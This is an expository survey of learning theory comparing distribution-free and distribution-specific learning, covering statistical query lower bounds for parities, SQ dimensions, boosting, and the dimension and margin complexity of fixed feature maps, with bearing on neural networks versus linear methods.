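# Distribution-free and distribution-specific learning: lower bounds for statistical queries and kernels, and what they say about neural networks

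## Learning under every input distribution and learning under one

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a program can infer from examples, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. Most of it builds on a model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In that model, a learner sees random inputs with their correct labels and has to produce a rule that labels most further inputs correctly. Valiant wanted this to work whatever random process supplies the inputs, and a guarantee of this kind is called distribution-free. Much later work fixes the process in advance, for instance as n independent tosses of a fair coin, and lets the learner take advantage of it. The resulting guarantee covers only that process and is called distribution-specific.

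Whether a result holds under every input distribution or only one matters when comparing neural networks with linear methods. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the network can build its own intermediate features from the data. A linear method fits only one layer of weights, on top of features chosen beforehand. Theorists have repeatedly proved that networks learn certain rules far more efficiently than linear methods can, but the earlier proofs all apply to specific input distributions, as Barzilai noted in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro's *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (2026) posed as an open problem whether the networks' advantage depends on fixing the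 distribution. Within months, two papers answered that it does not. Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) dealt with statistical query algorithms, which see the data only through approximate averages, and Barzilai's paper dealt with a two-layer network trained by gradient steps.

### The two guarantees

Let X be the set of possible inputs, here mostly strings x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. The target is the function h to be learned, which labels every input +1 or −1. The learner is not given h, but it is given a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that contains h. The set of all conjunctions is a standard example of a hypothesis class. A conjunction is true when certain bits have prescribed values. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions on n bits, because each bit can be required to be +1, required to be −1, or ignored.

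Inputs come from an input distribution D, a probability law on X. The learner receives a sample S of m independent draws from D, each with its label h(x), and outputs a rule g. The error of g is the chance that it mislabels a fresh input from the same D:

err(g; D, h) = Pr( g(x) ≠ h(x) ), where x comes from D.

Training and testing thus use the same distribution. Servedio, in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), defends this with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be worthless. A learner is efficient if its sample size m and running time are both bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed.

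Write A(S) for the rule that algorithm A outputs on the sample S. The two guarantees are then:

Distribution-free: ∃A ∀D ∀h ∈ H : E( err(A(S); D, h) ) ≤ ε

Distribution-specific, for one named D: ∃A ∀h ∈ H : E( err(A(S); D, h) ) ≤ ε

The average E is over the random sample and any random choices inside A. Valiant's version requires error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, hence the name "probably approximately correct", but the difference matters little for the results below. In the first line, "there is an algorithm" comes before "for every D", so a single algorithm, with a single budget of examples and time, must work for all distributions without being given D. In the second line, D is part of the problem statement, and the designer may build it into the algorithm.

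There is also a statement in between, which is easy to confuse with the distribution-free one:

∀D ∃A ∀h ∈ H : E( err(A(S); D, h) ) ≤ ε

This order of quantifiers also covers every distribution, but it allows a different algorithm for each. In *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020), Kamath, Montasser and Srebro interpret such an order as learning with unlimited unlabelled inputs, from which the learner can work out the distribution D and then choose features suited to it.

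Whether the learner is chosen before or after the input distribution D can decide whether a class is learnable. Suppose a learner can query only the correlations between the label and functions of the input that it chooses. Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that if the learner knows D, these queries are as powerful as queries for arbitrary averages over labelled examples, because the remaining averages depend only on the inputs and D determines them. This equivalence fails if the learner doesn't know D. Half-spaces, which label a point by the side of a plane it lies on, are an example. A single learner can learn them efficiently under every distribution from arbitrary averages, but not from correlations alone. So for each D there is an efficient correlation-based learner for half-spaces, but no single one works for all D.

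It may seem surprising that anyone can prove a distribution-free guarantee, given how many distributions there are. Conjunctions show how such a proof goes. Following Servedio, start with the conjunction of all 2n literals (every bit and every negated bit), and for each example with a true label, strike out the literals that are false on it. The surviving conjunction agrees with the whole sample. Now consider any fixed conjunction with error above ε. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing over all 3ⁿ conjunctions, the chance that any bad one survives is at most 3ⁿ · e^(−εm), and this falls below δ once

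m ≥ (1/ε) · (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, that comes to about 11,500 examples. The bound does not depend on the distribution D. The same argument works for any finite class H, with ln |H| in place of n ln 3, so even very large classes need only modest samples. They may still need an enormous amount of time, since finding a function in H that fits the sample can be a hard search problem. Much of the difficulty of distribution-free learning is therefore computational.

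### Fixed features, kernels and parity functions

A feature is a function of the input that yields a number, and a feature map φ lists p of them, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₚ(x)). A linear predictor over φ outputs the sign of a weighted sum:

g(x) = sign( w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₚφₚ(x) ).

The map is fixed if its designer settles on it before seeing any data, so that learning consists only of finding the weights w. This is a well-understood task. Each labelled example turns into one linear inequality in the unknown weights, linear programming solves the inequalities, and the resulting rule has small error under any D once the sample is somewhat larger than p/ε. If some map with few, easily computed features can express every function in H, then H is efficiently learnable in the distribution-free sense and nothing more is needed. (The smallest such p is the dimension complexity of H.)

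Fixed features can be powerful. A DNF formula is an OR of conjunctions, and researchers have sought a good algorithm for learning these formulas since Valiant's paper. According to Servedio, the fastest known distribution-free method learns a linear predictor whose fixed features are products of input bits. It handles DNFs with polynomially many terms in time about 2^(n^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

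A kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, and measures how similar two inputs' features are. Kernel methods fit a linear predictor on the features without computing them explicitly. The fitted predictor is a weighted sum of the similarities K(xᵢ, x) between the new input x and the sample inputs xᵢ, so the computer needs only values of K. The number of features can therefore be huge or even infinite. To keep the predictor from fitting arbitrary data, the method limits the length of w, the vector of weights on the features.

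Parities are the central functions in most of this subject. For a set T of bit positions, the parity function χ_T(x) is the product of the bits xᵢ with i in T. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits. Under the uniform distribution, where all inputs are equally likely, any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, because their product is a parity on a non-empty set and so averages to zero. A learner that works with averages therefore learns almost nothing about which parity is right by ruling one out.

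Parities also show why the kernel shortcut has limits. Take all 2ⁿ parities as features. The kernel is then

K(x, x′) = (1 + x₁x₁′)(1 + x₂x₂′) ⋯ (1 + xₙxₙ′),

which takes n multiplications to compute. But a factor is zero whenever the two inputs differ in that bit, so K equals 2ⁿ if x = x′ and 0 otherwise. Every input looks unlike every other, the fitted rule is zero everywhere outside the sample, and the method has memorised its examples and learned nothing else.

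Some algorithms can still learn parities efficiently. Written with zeros and ones, a parity is a sum modulo 2, so each example is a linear equation in the unknown set T, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time under any distribution. Barzilai points out that a sufficiently contrived network can simulate Gaussian elimination. The 2026 open problem therefore concerns "natural" networks, the kind people train in practice with standard gradient methods, which probably cannot learn general parities efficiently.

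### The XOR of two bits

The smallest interesting parity has two bits. If −1 stands for true and 1 for false, the product x₁x₂ is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

Can a linear rule on the raw bits, sign(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), compute it? The target is +1 at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which requires

w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₀ − w₁ − w₂ > 0.

Adding the two gives w₀ > 0. The target is −1 at the other two points, which requires

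w₀ + w₁ − w₂ < 0 and w₀ − w₁ + w₂ < 0,

and adding these gives w₀ < 0. The four conditions contradict each other, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four points wrong. Under the uniform distribution each point has probability 1/4, and no linear rule has error below 1/4. The rule sign(x₁ + x₂ − 1) attains this value, since it errs only at (−1, −1).

The argument counts points, but a distribution can give them any weights. The rule "predict x₁" is wrong exactly when x₂ = −1, so its error is 0.1 if the second bit is +1 nine times in ten, and 0 if the second bit is always +1. Another linear rule can do slightly better. By symmetry, for each of the four points there is a linear rule that is wrong only on that point, so the best linear error under any D is the probability of the least likely point. In the table, the first bit is a fair coin flip, independent of the second.

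| Second bit | Error of "predict x₁" | Best linear rule on raw bits | Linear rule with x₁x₂ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (uniform inputs) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +1 nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, x₁x₂ is a third feature, so the weights (0, 0, 1) reproduce the target at every point and the error is zero under every distribution.

This small example shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. The rule x₁ is perfect if x₂ is always +1, and the rule −x₁ is perfect if x₂ is always −1, but no single linear rule does well under both distributions. The uniform distribution is an even mixture of the two, so any linear rule's errors under them average at least 1/4. A learner that sees data can still pick the right sign under either of the two distributions, but neither sign is right under uniform inputs.

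Adding a product feature is less practical with more bits. Servedio recounts a result of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert from the 1960s that a polynomial whose sign equals the parity of n bits must have degree n, so no collection of products of fewer than n bits is enough to represent that parity. The designer could add the one product that matters if it were known, but the class contains 2ⁿ parities, any of which may be the target, and the features have to be chosen before seeing the data. A network can in principle learn the required product from the data.

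Whether gradient training finds that product depends on the distribution again. Karchmer and Malach, in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025), describe parities as extremely difficult for gradient descent under uniform inputs and much easier under biased product distributions, in which the bits are independent but lean to one side. The XOR calculation suggests why. Suppose every bit has average μ, and the target is the parity of k bits. The average of the label times xᵢ is μ^(k−1) if bit i belongs to the parity and μ^(k+1) if it does not. For k = 3 and μ = 0.8 these are 0.64 and about 0.41, a difference that a modest sample reveals, and the relevant bits stand out one by one. For fair coins μ is 0, both averages vanish, and single bits carry no information about the target. (A bias alone is no cure for long parities, since for constant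 μ both averages shrink exponentially with k.)

### Which way results carry over

A distribution-free learning algorithm must succeed under every distribution, so a class that is hard under even one distribution is hard in the distribution-free sense. Kamath and colleagues state that, for fixed features and kernels, distribution-free learning needs at least as many examples as learning under any single distribution D.

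Neither implication holds in reverse. Under a distribution that puts all its weight on one input, every class is easy to learn, because the learner sees the label once and repeats it. A less trivial example is the class of monotone functions, whose output never switches from true to false when an input bit switches from false to true. Servedio reports that a polynomial-time algorithm of Kearns, Li and Valiant learns any monotone function under the uniform distribution with an error below 1/2 by a margin of order 1/n. This is weak learning, which *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) defines as beating a coin toss by at least one over a polynomial. It is possible because a monotone function either takes one value often enough that a constant guess does well or correlates noticeably with a single input bit.

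Now let D be uniform over the inputs with exactly half of their bits true. No two of these inputs are comparable, meaning that neither can be turned into the other by only switching bits to true. Monotonicity therefore doesn't constrain their labels, and any labelling of them extends to a monotone function. For n = 20 there are 184,756 such inputs, and the number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. A learner that has seen the labels of a few thousand has no information about the rest. As a result, no algorithm with running time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than n, can weakly learn monotone functions distribution-free.

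Critics of the distribution-free model have this kind of construction in mind. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls it a weakness of PAC learning that an artificial, problematic distribution is enough to establish a negative result. The complaint is fair as far as practice goes, because inputs with exactly half their bits true may never turn up. It was also an early motive for studying learning under a known, well-behaved distribution. According to *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025), Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant introduced that setting in 1987 to get around the hardness of distribution-free learning.

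Learning under one distribution can be much faster than learning under every distribution. A conjunction of 20 literals is true on about one uniform input in a million, so a learner of DNF formulas can ignore long terms under uniform inputs, though the same terms may be true half the time under another distribution. Ignoring them leads to an algorithm with running time n^(O(log(n/ε))), far below the distribution-free bound quoted above. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) gives a sharper contrast. Intersections of polynomially many half-spaces can be learned in quasi-polynomial time under uniform inputs, but no subexponential-time algorithm is known for the intersection of even two in the distribution-free setting. Both gaps are between known algorithms, so they might close, unlike the gap for monotone functions.

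A restricted class can also be as hard to learn as the general class under some input distributions. In a read-once DNF each variable occurs at most once, and such formulas are learnable in polynomial time under uniform inputs. Any DNF becomes read-once if each occurrence of a variable is replaced with a new variable. If the distribution always sets the copies of a variable equal, learning the new formula is exactly as hard as learning the original. A reduction of this type shows that read-once DNFs are efficiently learnable under every distribution only if all polynomial-size DNFs are.

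In the distribution-free model, boosting turns any weak learner into a strong one by running it repeatedly on reweighted examples and combining the resulting rules. This can fail when the weak learner works under only one distribution, because reweighting changes the distribution. Reyzin gives an example with targets of the form "x₁ is true, or a certain parity of the other bits is true". Under uniform inputs, always guessing "true" is right three times in four, which is excellent for a weak learner. Once the weight moves to the inputs where x₁ is false, the target is just the parity, and the same guess is right only half the time.

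*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives evidence that neither a "nice" input distribution nor a "nice" target is enough by itself for gradient-based methods to succeed. Some simple targets are hard to learn even under nice input distributions, and every target in a certain nice class is hard to learn under some input distribution.

Several recent papers study settings between these extremes. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) requires learners to succeed on all samplable distributions, those that an efficient program can generate, rather than on all distributions. The two papers on lifting start with learners for uniform inputs and extend them to wider families of structured distributions.

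Separating two methods requires a positive result for one and a negative result for the other. Requiring learning under every input distribution, rather than under one, makes the positive result harder to prove and the negative result easier. We call a feature map small if it has few enough features to be practical to compute with.

| Kind of separation | Proof for the network | Proof against fixed features |
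|---|---|---|
| Under one named D | It learns every h in H under D | Every cheap map fails for some h under D |
| Distribution-free | It learns every h in H under every D | Every cheap map fails for some h under some D, possibly a different D for each map |

Going from the first row to the second makes it harder for the network to succeed and easier to show that fixed features fail, so a separation of one kind does not imply the other. A network that beats every small feature map under a biased distribution may fail under the uniform one, in which case there is no distribution-free separation. Conversely, the D under which a feature map fails may depend on the map, so there may be no single distribution under which the network beats them all. A distribution-free separation implies a distribution-specific one only if every small map fails under the same D, since the network succeeds under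 every distribution, including that one.

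## 1993–2017: Statistical queries and the lower bounds they give

Monotone functions are hard under the distribution on half-true inputs because the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the unseen labels. But slightly more than n random examples usually determine a parity, so a lower bound for parities has to restrict how the learner uses its data. Kearns proposed such a restriction in 1993 in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. His learner receives only approximate averages over all examples, never an individual example.

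### The oracle

The learner submits a query (q, τ). The function q turns a labelled example (x, y) into a number between −1 and 1, and τ > 0 is the tolerance. An oracle returns a number v with

E( q(x, h(x)) ) − τ ≤ v ≤ E( q(x, h(x)) ) + τ, where x comes from D.

The oracle may return any number in this range, and the learner has to succeed whichever it returns. A learner is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, 1/τ is at most polynomial, and each q takes polynomial time to compute. The limits on q and τ matter because, as Szörényi notes in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*, a single query with unbounded values could encode the labels of nearly all inputs in the digits of one number.

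Anyone with random examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over about 1/τ² of them, up to a logarithmic factor. Every efficient statistical query (SQ) learner therefore gives an efficient learner in Valiant's sense.

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions has a version of this kind. For each of the 2n literals, the learner queries the probability that the literal is false while the label is true. This probability is zero for every literal in the target. The learner keeps each literal whose answer is at most τ, so each kept literal has a true probability of at most 2τ. The resulting conjunction contains all the target's literals, so it errs only when the target is true and some kept literal is false. This happens with probability at most 2n · 2τ, so setting τ = ε/(4n) makes the error at most ε.

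For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this means 200 queries with tolerance τ = 0.000025. The corresponding sample size, 1/τ², is 1.6 billion examples, compared with about 11,500 for the original algorithm. Much of that gap comes from the fixed tolerance, because a probability near zero takes far fewer examples to estimate to within the same tolerance than one near a half. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) defined a stronger oracle whose accuracy varies with the probability, as it does for real samples. Under that oracle, the number of examples needed here is on the order of 1/τ, or 40,000.

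### Correlational queries and noisy labels

Because y is either +1 or −1, every query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y · b(x), with a(x) = ( q(x, 1) + q(x, −1) ) / 2 and b(x) = ( q(x, 1) − q(x, −1) ) / 2.

The average of a(x) depends only on the inputs, and the average of h(x)b(x) is the correlation between the target and b. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) is a query for a correlation alone, answered to within τ. Because of this decomposition, correlational queries lose no power when the learner knows D. Reyzin credits the decomposition to *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002).

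The same split explains why SQ learners tolerate noise, which was Kearns's reason for introducing them. Suppose each label is independently wrong with probability η < 1/2. The average of a(x) does not change, and every correlation shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, so the learner can estimate the correlation from the noisy data and divide by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.4 the factor is 0.2, so the estimate must be five times more precise, which takes about 25 times as many examples. If the learner doesn't know η, it can try a grid of values and keep the rule that agrees best with a fresh noisy sample. (Kearns's own proof separates the inputs on which the label affects q from those on which it does not, and reaches the same result.) The original elimination algorithm does not tolerate noise, because one mislabelled example can eliminate a literal that belongs in the target.

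Kearns found that nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable has an efficient SQ learner, though some algorithms needed reworking. Feldman and colleagues later listed methods for general statistical problems that have SQ counterparts, including k-means, principal component analysis, simulated annealing and gradient descent. They knew of only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination over a finite field. A lower bound against statistical queries therefore applies to most of the methods people use.

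### Why parities need exponentially many queries

Let D be uniform over the 2ⁿ inputs. The product of two different parities averages to zero, and the square of any parity is 1, so the parities are orthonormal.

Take any query and let b be its correlational part, with values between −1 and 1. Write c_T for the correlation of b with the parity χ_T. Expanding a square and using orthonormality gives

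0 ≤ E( (b − Σ c_T χ_T)² ) = E(b²) − Σ c_T²,

where the sums run over all 2ⁿ sets T. Hence Σ c_T² ≤ 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ in absolute value.

Now let the oracle answer every query with the average of a(x), as if the correlation were zero. This is a legitimate answer for every target whose correlation with b is at most τ, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² parities. After k queries, at least 2ⁿ − k/τ² parities still fit all the answers. If two remain, the learner cannot tell which is the target, and since they differ on half the inputs, no rule has error below 1/4 for both. To guarantee an error below 1/4, the learner needs

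k ≥ τ² (2ⁿ − 1).

Even weak learning takes about τ²2ⁿ queries. A rule with error at most 1/2 − γ has correlation at least 2γ with the target, and by the same inequality it can be that correlated with at most 1/(4γ²) parities. Adapting later queries to earlier answers doesn't help, because the answers don't depend on the target and the learner could have predicted them. If the learner is randomized, we can draw the target at random, and each query then has a chance of at most 1/(τ²2ⁿ) of ruling the target in or out.

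The table uses τ = 0.001, so that one query rules out at most a million parities.

| Bits n | Parities | Queries needed | Noiseless examples for Gaussian elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | about 1,070 | 40 |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.15 × 10¹² | 70 |

At n = 30 the bound is no obstacle in practice. At n = 60 it is over a trillion queries, and if the learner averages a million examples for each, it evaluates a function about 2⁶⁰ times, which is no better than trying every parity. A different tolerance would not change the total, because a coarser query needs fewer examples but rules out fewer parities.

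Parities remain hard to learn from statistical queries even when the oracle's errors come from random sampling instead of an adversary. Reyzin's survey covers a result of Yang for "honest" queries, where the oracle averages q over a fresh random sample. Learning parities with these queries still requires a total number of examples of order 2ⁿ.

The last column of the table shows how far the bound is from a limit on learning in general. The chance that n + 10 random equations modulo 2 leave the target undetermined is below 1 in 1,000, and solving them for n = 60 takes a few hundred thousand bit operations. Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it combines individual examples exactly, which also makes it sensitive to wrong labels. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that 70 examples are all correct is only about 1 in 1,600, and a single wrong equation usually spoils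 the solution.

Some noise-tolerant learning algorithms, however, cannot be expressed as efficient statistical query algorithms. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) gave a slightly subexponential algorithm for learning parities with noisy labels. It runs in polynomial time when the parity involves only about the first log n · log log n bits, but learning this class with statistical queries takes superpolynomially many of them.

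### From parities to any class

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) extended the parity argument to arbitrary classes. The SQ dimension of a class H under a distribution D is now usually defined as the largest d for which H contains d functions whose pairwise correlations under D are all between −1/d and 1/d. The 1994 definition had 1/d³ in place of 1/d. Under the uniform distribution, the SQ dimension of parities is 2ⁿ.

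The functions are now only nearly orthogonal, so the expansion above needs a substitute, which Szörényi supplied with a short argument. Let A be the set of those among the d functions whose correlation with b is at least τ. The sum of the functions in A has correlation at least |A|τ with b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that correlation is at most the root mean square of the sum, which gives

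|A|² τ² ≤ |A| + |A|²/d, and so |A| ≤ d / (dτ² − 1) whenever dτ² > 1.

The same holds for correlations below −τ. One query rules out at most twice this number, so the learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

There is a matching algorithm for weak learning. Its designer lists functions from H whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/(d + 1) in absolute value, until no other function in H can be added. By the definition of d, the list has at most d members. The target is either on the list or has a correlation above 1/(d + 1) in absolute value with some member, since otherwise it could have been added. The learner queries the target's correlation with each member to within 1/(3(d + 1)) and outputs the member with the largest estimate in absolute value, negated if the estimate is negative. This rule has an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(6(d + 1)). The SQ dimension therefore gives, up to a polynomial,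 the number of queries that weak learning takes under D. The designer has to know D to draw up the list, and finding the list may take a very long time.

The main application was to DNF formulas and decision trees. A parity of log₂ n bits has a DNF formula with n/2 terms. For n = 1,024 there are about 3.3 × 10²³ parities of 10 bits, all uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so learning 512-term DNFs at tolerance 0.001 takes at least 3 × 10¹⁷ queries. In general, the number of queries grows as n^(Ω(log n)), meaning at least n raised to a constant multiple of log n. When ε is constant, the running time of the algorithm for uniform inputs that ignores long terms has the same form, so statistical queries cannot improve on it by much. Blum and colleagues point out that the bound also covers ID3 and its variants, which are widely used to grow decision trees.

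The SQ dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in H can label in every possible way. The VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs when its running time is unlimited. For parities, the VC dimension is only n. However, Reyzin cites a theorem of Sherstov that a class of VC dimension d has SQ dimension at most 2^(O(d)) under every distribution.

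### Boosting, and where it fails under one distribution

The SQ dimension concerns weak learning. In Valiant's model, boosting removes the difference between weak and strong learning. *General bounds on statistical query learning and PAC learning with noise* (Aslam and Decatur, 1998) extended boosting to statistical queries.

Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, describes the boosting procedure, which builds on a scheme of Freund's. The weak learner first finds a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ under D. The booster then shifts weight towards the examples this rule gets wrong and runs the weak learner again under the new distribution D₂, then under D₃, and so on. After about ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) rounds, the majority vote of the rules has error at most ε under the original D. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 230 rounds.

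With examples in hand, the booster can produce D₂ by discarding some of them at random. An SQ learner has no examples to discard, but it can convert a query about the reweighted distribution Dⱼ into two queries about D:

average of q under Dⱼ = E( w(x, y) q(x, y) ) / E( w(x, y) ).

The weight w(x, y) depends only on how many of the earlier rules label x as y, so the learner can compute it. A small denominator requires a very fine tolerance, but the learner can stop once the denominator falls below a constant times ε², because the vote so far is then accurate enough. In terms of ε, the number of queries grows only as log²(1/ε), and 1/τ grows as (1/ε) log(1/ε).

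All of this requires a weak learner that works under D₂, D₃ and every later distribution. In the earlier example of "x₁ is true, or a certain parity of the other bits is true", the procedure stalls at the third rule. Under uniform inputs, the rules "always true" and "predict x₁" each have error 1/4, and they disagree exactly when x₁ is false. A third rule could improve their vote only by beating chance on those inputs, and finding such a rule takes exponentially many queries.

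The SQ dimension does not reflect this difficulty. Any two functions in the class agree on three quarters of the inputs, so their correlation is 1/2, and at most two of them can meet the condition in the definition. The dimension is therefore 2, although the class has 2ⁿ⁻¹ functions that a learner cannot tell apart.

### Dimensions for strong learning

By 2007, Simon had given a rather involved characterisation of strong SQ learning under a known distribution. Szörényi and Feldman each gave a simpler one in 2009, and Feldman's full paper appeared in 2012.

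Szörényi's strong SQ dimension is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1 − ε in absolute value and lie within 1/d of one another. The correlations no longer need to be near zero. For the "x₁ or parity" class they all equal 1/2, so the dimension is 2ⁿ⁻¹ and reflects the true difficulty. The proof is similar to the one for weak learning. A query has nearly the same correlation with most of the d functions, and the oracle returns that common value.

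Feldman's definition achieves the same thing by subtraction. It subtracts a function g, with values between −1 and 1, from every function in the class and keeps the differences whose mean square is at least ε. The dimension is the largest SQ dimension of any such set of differences, over all choices of g. One can think of g as the learner's current guess and the differences as what it still has to learn. In the example, if g is +1 where x₁ is true and 0 elsewhere, the differences are zero where x₁ is true and parities where it is false, so they are all uncorrelated.

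Szörényi's analysis also implies that if any SQ algorithm strongly learns a class under a known distribution D with polynomially many queries, then so does every algorithm that repeatedly proposes a function from the class that is consistent with the answers so far. Under a known distribution, clever choices of query can reduce computing time but cannot reduce the number of queries from exponential to polynomial. According to Reyzin, a variant of Feldman's dimension also covers agnostic learning, where there may be no function in the class that fits the labels perfectly. This variant implies that even conjunctions cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries in the agnostic setting.

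### When the distribution is unknown

Each of these dimensions describes learning under one fixed distribution D. A natural conjecture was that distribution-free SQ learning has the same complexity as SQ learning under the worst D. The analogous statement is true for the number of examples a learner needs, and for SQ learners that receive unlabelled inputs as well as query answers.

Szörényi had already shown that a small SQ dimension doesn't always mean that few queries suffice when the distribution D is unknown. The example is the class of singletons, functions that single out one input from all the others. Their SQ dimension is at most 5 under every distribution, but a learner that doesn't know D and may query only the target's correlations with singletons needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The example depends on this restriction on queries, because singletons are conjunctions (up to negation)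 and a learner with unrestricted queries can learn them easily.

Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, refuted the conjecture without any such restriction, using a dimension that does not presuppose a known D. It treats an input distribution and a target together, as one probability law P on labelled examples. Fix a reference law P₀ under which every rule has error above ε, and draw P at random from some collection of possible laws. Now consider the largest fraction of the collection that one query can tell apart from the reference:

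κ = max over q of Pr( |E_P(q) − E_P₀(q)| > τ ).

The dimension is the largest value of 1/κ over all choices of reference and collection. For parities, let P₀ be the distribution with uniform inputs and independent fair coin flips as labels. One query detects at most a fraction 1/(τ²2ⁿ) of the parities, so the dimension is at least τ²2ⁿ, as before. But the collection may now pair each target with its own input distribution.

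Feldman proved that a learner needs about d queries, where d is this dimension, and that about d · log|X| / τ² are enough, up to logarithmic factors and small changes in ε and τ. Under a known distribution the factor log|X| drops out. The learner that achieves the upper bound keeps a guess P₀ at the true law and tests the best rule for P₀. If the rule fails the test, some query must distinguish P₀ from the true law, and the learner uses the answer to correct P₀. It makes at most on the order of log|X| / τ² corrections. The theorem bounds only the number of queries, so the method may take an enormous amount of computation.

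The class that refutes the conjecture consists of lines over a finite field. The inputs are pairs (z₁, z₂) of remainders modulo a prime p, and each target is true exactly on the line z₂ = a₁z₁ + a₂ for some a₁ and a₂.

Suppose first that the learner knows D. It queries the label of every input whose probability is at least ε²/12. There are at most 12/ε² such inputs. It then tests the rule that gives these inputs their correct labels and predicts "false" everywhere else. If the rule isn't good enough, the remaining points on the true line must have total probability at least 2ε/3. Two lines share at most one point, and each remaining point has probability below ε²/12, so fewer than 2/ε lines can meet this condition. The learner uses D to find these lines and tests them one by one. For ε = 0.1, the procedure takes about 1,220 queries with tolerance 0.0008, however large p is.

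If D is unknown, it can put about half its weight on the target line and spread the rest evenly over the grid. For most lines, every query then has nearly the same average as under uniform inputs with coin-flip labels. Feldman proved that a learner with tolerance 1/t, where t = (p/32)^(1/4), needs at least t/2 − 1 queries to get its error below 1/2 − 1/t. For the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1 that is about 8,190 queries, and the number grows without limit as p increases. Therefore, no function of the worst-case SQ complexity under a known D can bound the complexity of distribution-free SQ learning.

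The problem is easy to solve from ordinary examples. Two different points labeled "true" determine the line, and the class has VC dimension 2. A learner can even cope with random label noise by trying every line through two sample points and keeping the one that agrees best with the labels. An SQ learner cannot look at individual points, and if it does not know D, it has no list of candidate lines to test.

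## 2002–2010: How many fixed features a class needs

A feature map fixed in advance must work for every distribution, so its designer faces the same difficulty as an SQ learner that does not know D. Between 2002 and 2010, researchers found ways to prove that a class needs many fixed features, or that no kernel separates it with a reasonable margin. Many of their tools came from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function when each holds only part of the input.

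### Three quantities that mention no distribution

Write the class H as a matrix with a row for each function h, a column for each input x, and the label h(x) as the entry. Let M be the number of functions and N the number of inputs. An embedding assigns a weight vector w_h to each function and a feature vector φ(x) to each input so that

h(x) · ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ > 0 for every h in H and every x in X.

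The dimension complexity dc(H) is the smallest number of coordinates an embedding of H can have. In *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) asked how small it can be for a class that can be learned from few examples.

The sign rank of the matrix is the lowest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs as its own. It equals dc(H) because the inner products ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ of an embedding with r coordinates form a matrix of rank at most r, and any matrix of rank r factors into such inner products.

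Margin complexity limits lengths instead of the number of coordinates. All vectors have length 1, there may be infinitely many coordinates, and the condition becomes

h(x) · ⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ ≥ γ for every h in H and every x in X.

The margin complexity mc(H) is 1/γ for the largest γ that any embedding achieves.

In both definitions the quantifiers run ∃φ ∀h ∃w ∀x, and no input distribution appears. The condition applies to each input separately, so the predictor w_h has error zero under every D. This is a strict requirement, since a map that forces one mistake on one input does not count, however unlikely that input is. (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro later studied versions that allow some error.)

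Every class has two trivial embeddings, one with a feature for each input and one with a feature for each function, so dc(H) is at most the smaller of M and N, and mc(H) is at most the smaller of √M and √N. For functions on 20-bit inputs, about a million features always suffice, and a margin of 1/1,024 is always possible.

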